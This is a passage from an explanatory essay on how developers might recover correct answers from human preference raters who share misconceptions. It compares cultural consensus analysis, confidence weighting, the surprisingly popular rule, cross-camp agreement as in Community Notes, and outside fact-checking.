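A developer could look up some answers and set them in advance. In this example, setting the answers for three of the six misconceptions would give all five raters equal weight, so the method would still choose the false answers for the other three. Setting a fourth would give Dina and Emil more weight than the others, and the method would then correct the last two.

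Knowing which groups raters belong to doesn't solve the problem. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen et al., 2021) found that native English speakers marked 16.9% of a set of Wikipedia comments as toxic, while other raters marked 11.8%. Its method, GroupAnno, uses such group differences to estimate the labelling habits of raters who have labelled few items. But GroupAnno starts from majority votes and assumes that raters' labels are independent once the true label is fixed. It could detect that two groups answer differently and still choose the larger group's answer.

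### Testing for more than one answer key

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask people about their culture and don't know the answers themselves. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a method, now called cultural consensus analysis, that also tests whether the people questioned share one set of answers.

The method compares every pair of informants. If each question has two possible answers and a pair agrees on a share M of the questions, their match corrected for guessing is 2M − 1. If everyone draws on the same answer key and guesses when they don't know, this should equal the product of the two people's competence, the share of answers each knows. For example, people with competence of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a corrected match of 0.72. Factor analysis then checks whether one competence score per person explains all the matches. If it does,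 the first factor is positive for everyone and several times larger than the second.

In Guatemala, the researchers used answers from 24 people who had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. The first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, so these people shared an answer key. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first factor. They had no common key for remedies, and the researchers didn't find two separate keys either.

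The test could expose a local misconception in a mixed pool, but only if the groups disagree on enough of the questions. In the earlier example, there are two equal groups, each with its own myth about ten of 100 questions. If everyone followed their group's answer key except for some random guessing, the first factor would be positive for everyone and four times as large as the second, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign of a single culture. The split would be obvious on a set made up only of questions where the developer suspected local myths. The analysis still wouldn't show which group was right, but it would show the developer which questions to check.

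If everyone shares the misconception, their answers show no split. Romney and colleagues gave 41 Californian students a 40-question general knowledge test and recovered the correct answer to all but one question from their responses. Most of the students wrongly thought that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, so the method recorded that as correct. Romney and colleagues wrote that one can never guard against such errors completely.

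In a more serious example from the Guatemalan data, 17 of the 24 people said that polio wasn't contagious, though it spreads from person to person. The researchers report that the method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence, so it almost certainly put polio among the non-contagious ones. That is the right result for an anthropologist studying what people in the town believe, but a developer who used it to train a model's medical answers would teach the model something false.

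### Weighting answers by confidence

Developers sometimes ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer. If informed raters are more confident than mistaken ones, giving confident choices more weight could let the correct answer win. To overturn a 60 to 40 majority, the 40 informed raters would need more than one and a half times the average weight of the 60 mistaken ones.

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, tested whether people are more confident when their answers are correct. He gave 41 psychology students in Haifa a set of 105 two-choice general knowledge questions, deliberately including misleading ones, and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. A clear majority chose the right answer to 35 questions and the wrong answer to 13, and answers to the rest were more evenly divided.

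On the 35 questions that most students got right, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of +0.47 within each person's answers. On the 13 that most got wrong, the correlation was −0.24, so students tended to be more confident when they were wrong. They averaged 69% confidence on those 13 questions and got 23% of them right. The pattern was the same among students with above-average scores. Answering speed was no better as a sign of knowledge, because students chose the popular answer faster whether or not it was true.

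On the misleading questions, confidence averaged about 70% for wrong answers and 66% for right ones. Weighting these answers by those figures would do little harm, since it would raise the wrong answer's share only from 77% to about 78%. The bigger problem is that the minority who knew the answer were no surer than people who were guessing, so a developer could not use confidence to identify them.

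Koriat's explanation is that people sample clues from a shared set and feel confident when the clues agree. A person who is asked whether antibiotics help with flu might remember a prescription, a quick recovery and a relative's advice, all of which suggest that antibiotics help. Other people with similar experiences will reach the same answer with similar confidence.

Relying on the most confident person has a larger effect. In Koriat (2015), *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, using the more confident person's answer in each pair was more accurate than the better member on questions that most people got right, but less accurate than the worse member on misleading questions. Letting the pairs talk made their answers to the misleading questions even less accurate and made them more confident in their errors. The tasks were to judge which of two lines was longer and to answer true-or-false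 questions about geography. Discussion works better when one person can demonstrate the answer. In experiments by Trouche and colleagues that Koriat cites, groups solving reasoning problems tended to adopt the correct solution even if its supporter was less confident.

Developers can use payment to find out who is unsure. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) paid 52 students ten tokens for a right answer, six for "I am not sure" and nothing for a wrong one, so giving a definite answer made sense only for students who were at least 60% sure of it. The students then saw a summary of other people's answers and could revise their own, over ten rounds. About half of the answers that began as "not sure" ended up correct, compared with a quarter of those that began wrong. These figures are rough because there were only five questions, but they suggest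 that showing raters each other's choices helps those who don't know the answer much more than those who hold a misconception.

### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Most people who wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania assume that nearly everyone agrees with them. People who know the capital is Harrisburg often expect to be outnumbered, because they can see why others would say Philadelphia. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used this difference to find the correct answer. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people choose than the group predicted on average.

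Suppose that 65% of raters choose the false answer about antibiotics and viruses. These raters predict that 90% of all raters will choose it, and the 35% who know the truth predict 70%. The average prediction is 0.65 × 90 + 0.35 × 70 = 83%. Only 65% choose the false answer, so it is less popular than predicted. The true answer wins because 35% choose it, which is more than the predicted 17%.

In general, let e be the share who choose the false answer, p the share they predict will choose it, and q the share that the informed raters predict will choose it. The truth wins when

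(1 − e)q > e(1 − p).

With e at 65% and p at 90%, q has to be above about 19%. So the informed raters don't need to know that they are a minority, as long as they realise that a fair number of people are wrong. The table shows the results for other conditions.

| Situation | Choose the false answer | Prediction by those who choose it | Prediction by the informed | Average prediction | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
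| The informed expect many errors | 65% | 90% | 70% | 83% | True answer |
| The informed think most people know | 65% | 90% | 15% | 64% | False answer |
| Everyone knows how opinion divides | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | Neither |
| Nobody knows the truth | 100% | 95% | None | 95% | False answer |
| Outsiders have never heard of a local myth | 27.5% | 80% | 2% | 23% | False answer |

The last row matters for a diverse pool. A quarter of the raters belong to a group with a myth that 80% of its members and 10% of everyone else would choose. An ordinary vote would easily reject the myth. But outsiders who have never heard of it expect almost nobody to choose it, so its 27.5% share is higher than predicted and the rule selects it. The proof by Prelec and colleagues assumes that everyone agrees on how people would answer if each possibility were true. Raters from different countries often don't, so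 the rule could select a false belief that pooling had cancelled.

The rule has nevertheless beaten voting in experiments. Prelec and colleagues tested it on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which they had also measured confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

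The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals, where every question named the state's largest city, but by only 14% on general knowledge, although the researchers had selected the general knowledge questions so that about half would mislead most people. Only the general knowledge study used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, so its participants probably resembled raters most closely. Their average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, so the predictions gave the rule little information.

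Preference datasets often have too few raters per comparison for this method. Suppose that 10% of raters slip on an easy question and predict an even split, while the others correctly predict that 10% will slip. In a large pool, the false answer gets 10% of the vote against an average prediction of 14%, so the method picks the true answer. In a panel of five with one slip, the false answer gets 20% of the vote against a prediction of 18%, so the method picks the false one. At least one of five raters will slip 41% of the time, so the method will fail that often, while a majority vote will fail less than 1% of the time. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) treats the usual statistic as unsuitable for its panel of three AI models and combines their predictions in another way.

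None of these rules has helped AI judges much. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open language models yes-or-no questions from four collections, repeating each question 25 times at each of two randomness settings. They tried majority voting, two kinds of confidence weighting, weighting by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule, but none consistently improved accuracy. The models were better at predicting each other's answers than at identifying the truth.

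On a small set of very hard questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. But on the other collections this reversed rule did no better than chance, and a developer couldn't know when to use it without already having some of the answers. The researchers contrast these models with human crowds, whose varied experience they say keeps errors from coinciding too much, but on subjects like antibiotics and learning styles many people share the same misconceptions.

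### Requiring agreement between opposed camps

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, shows a correction under a post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Meta began testing a system based on X's published algorithm in 2025. In simplified form, the algorithm fits this equation to volunteers' ratings of the notes:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

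The algorithm estimates both viewpoints from the pattern of past ratings. When one camp likes a note and the other dislikes it, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the difference, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If both camps like a note, viewpoint can't explain its ratings, so the score rises.

A developer could apply the same idea to preference data by requiring an answer to win in each camp separately. Suppose that 80% of one camp and 10% of the other believe a myth, and the first camp supplies 80% of the raters. In an ordinary vote, the myth wins with 66%. Under the new rule, the second camp blocks the myth, but the first camp also blocks the true answer, so neither earns a reward. The model then keeps whatever tendency it had before, which is better than rewarding the myth but doesn't teach the model the truth.

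The rule can therefore leave many questions undecided. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported in 2025 that over 90% of the notes people write on X never appear publicly. Some of those notes are probably poor or unnecessary, so the figure doesn't measure how often the rule blocks a true correction.

A false belief that is common in both camps still passes a test of agreement between them. The belief that antibiotics treat colds and flu would pass if the camps were any two of the eleven countries where it was the most common answer in the World Health Organization's survey. Dividing raters by politics would also fail to catch false beliefs unrelated to politics. If supporters of rival Korean parties are equally likely to believe in fan death, the idea that sleeping in a closed room with a running fan can kill, their agreement is not evidence that the belief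 is true.

### Bringing in evidence from outside the pool

All of these methods infer the right answer from the pattern of raters' answers, but the same pattern can arise whether the majority is right or wrong. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with identical votes and confidence but different correct answers. Adding raters' predictions of how others will answer distinguishes the two questions, but only if some raters have the relevant evidence. No weighting can supply evidence that nobody in the pool has. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues and Manrique and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about panels of language models, and both recommend grounding answers in outside information.

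Checking a source gives raters evidence that doesn't depend on what they already believe. For example, a rater who has read a trial comparing recovery times for colds treated with antibiotics or a placebo can correct a misconception that everyone else in the pool holds. Since the same claim may come up in hundreds of prompts, a developer could also check it once and apply the result to all of them.

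Since raters who feel certain won't search on their own, a developer could have someone list the factual claims in both answers and find evidence for each before the raters choose. The evidence also needs to rest on more than popular belief. Korean newspaper reports of fan death, for example, repeat the misconception, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of it.

Testing raters' knowledge provides an outside standard for deciding whom to trust, but agreement with other raters doesn't. In the study of undergraduate marking, one method of combining the three AI models gives more weight to those that did better on calibration work from the same institution. Weighting raters this way would have favoured Dina and Emil from the start.

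The test has to cover the subject being rated. Suppose that 35% of a pool know the truth about antibiotics. If 80% of these informed raters pass a test on common medical errors and only 20% of the others do, about 68% of those who pass will know the truth, so the majority will be correct. If the test covers general knowledge instead, and 50% of the informed raters and 40% of the others pass, only about 40% of those who pass will know the truth. Recruiting people by their training works the same way, but a degree is a rougher test.

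Developers can't check every answer, so they have to choose which ones to check. Close votes, separate answer keys and surprising predictions all point to questions worth checking, but a misconception that nearly everyone shares produces none of these signs. To find one, a developer would have to check a random sample of the answers on which raters agree. If 2% of those answers were false, checking 150 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one.
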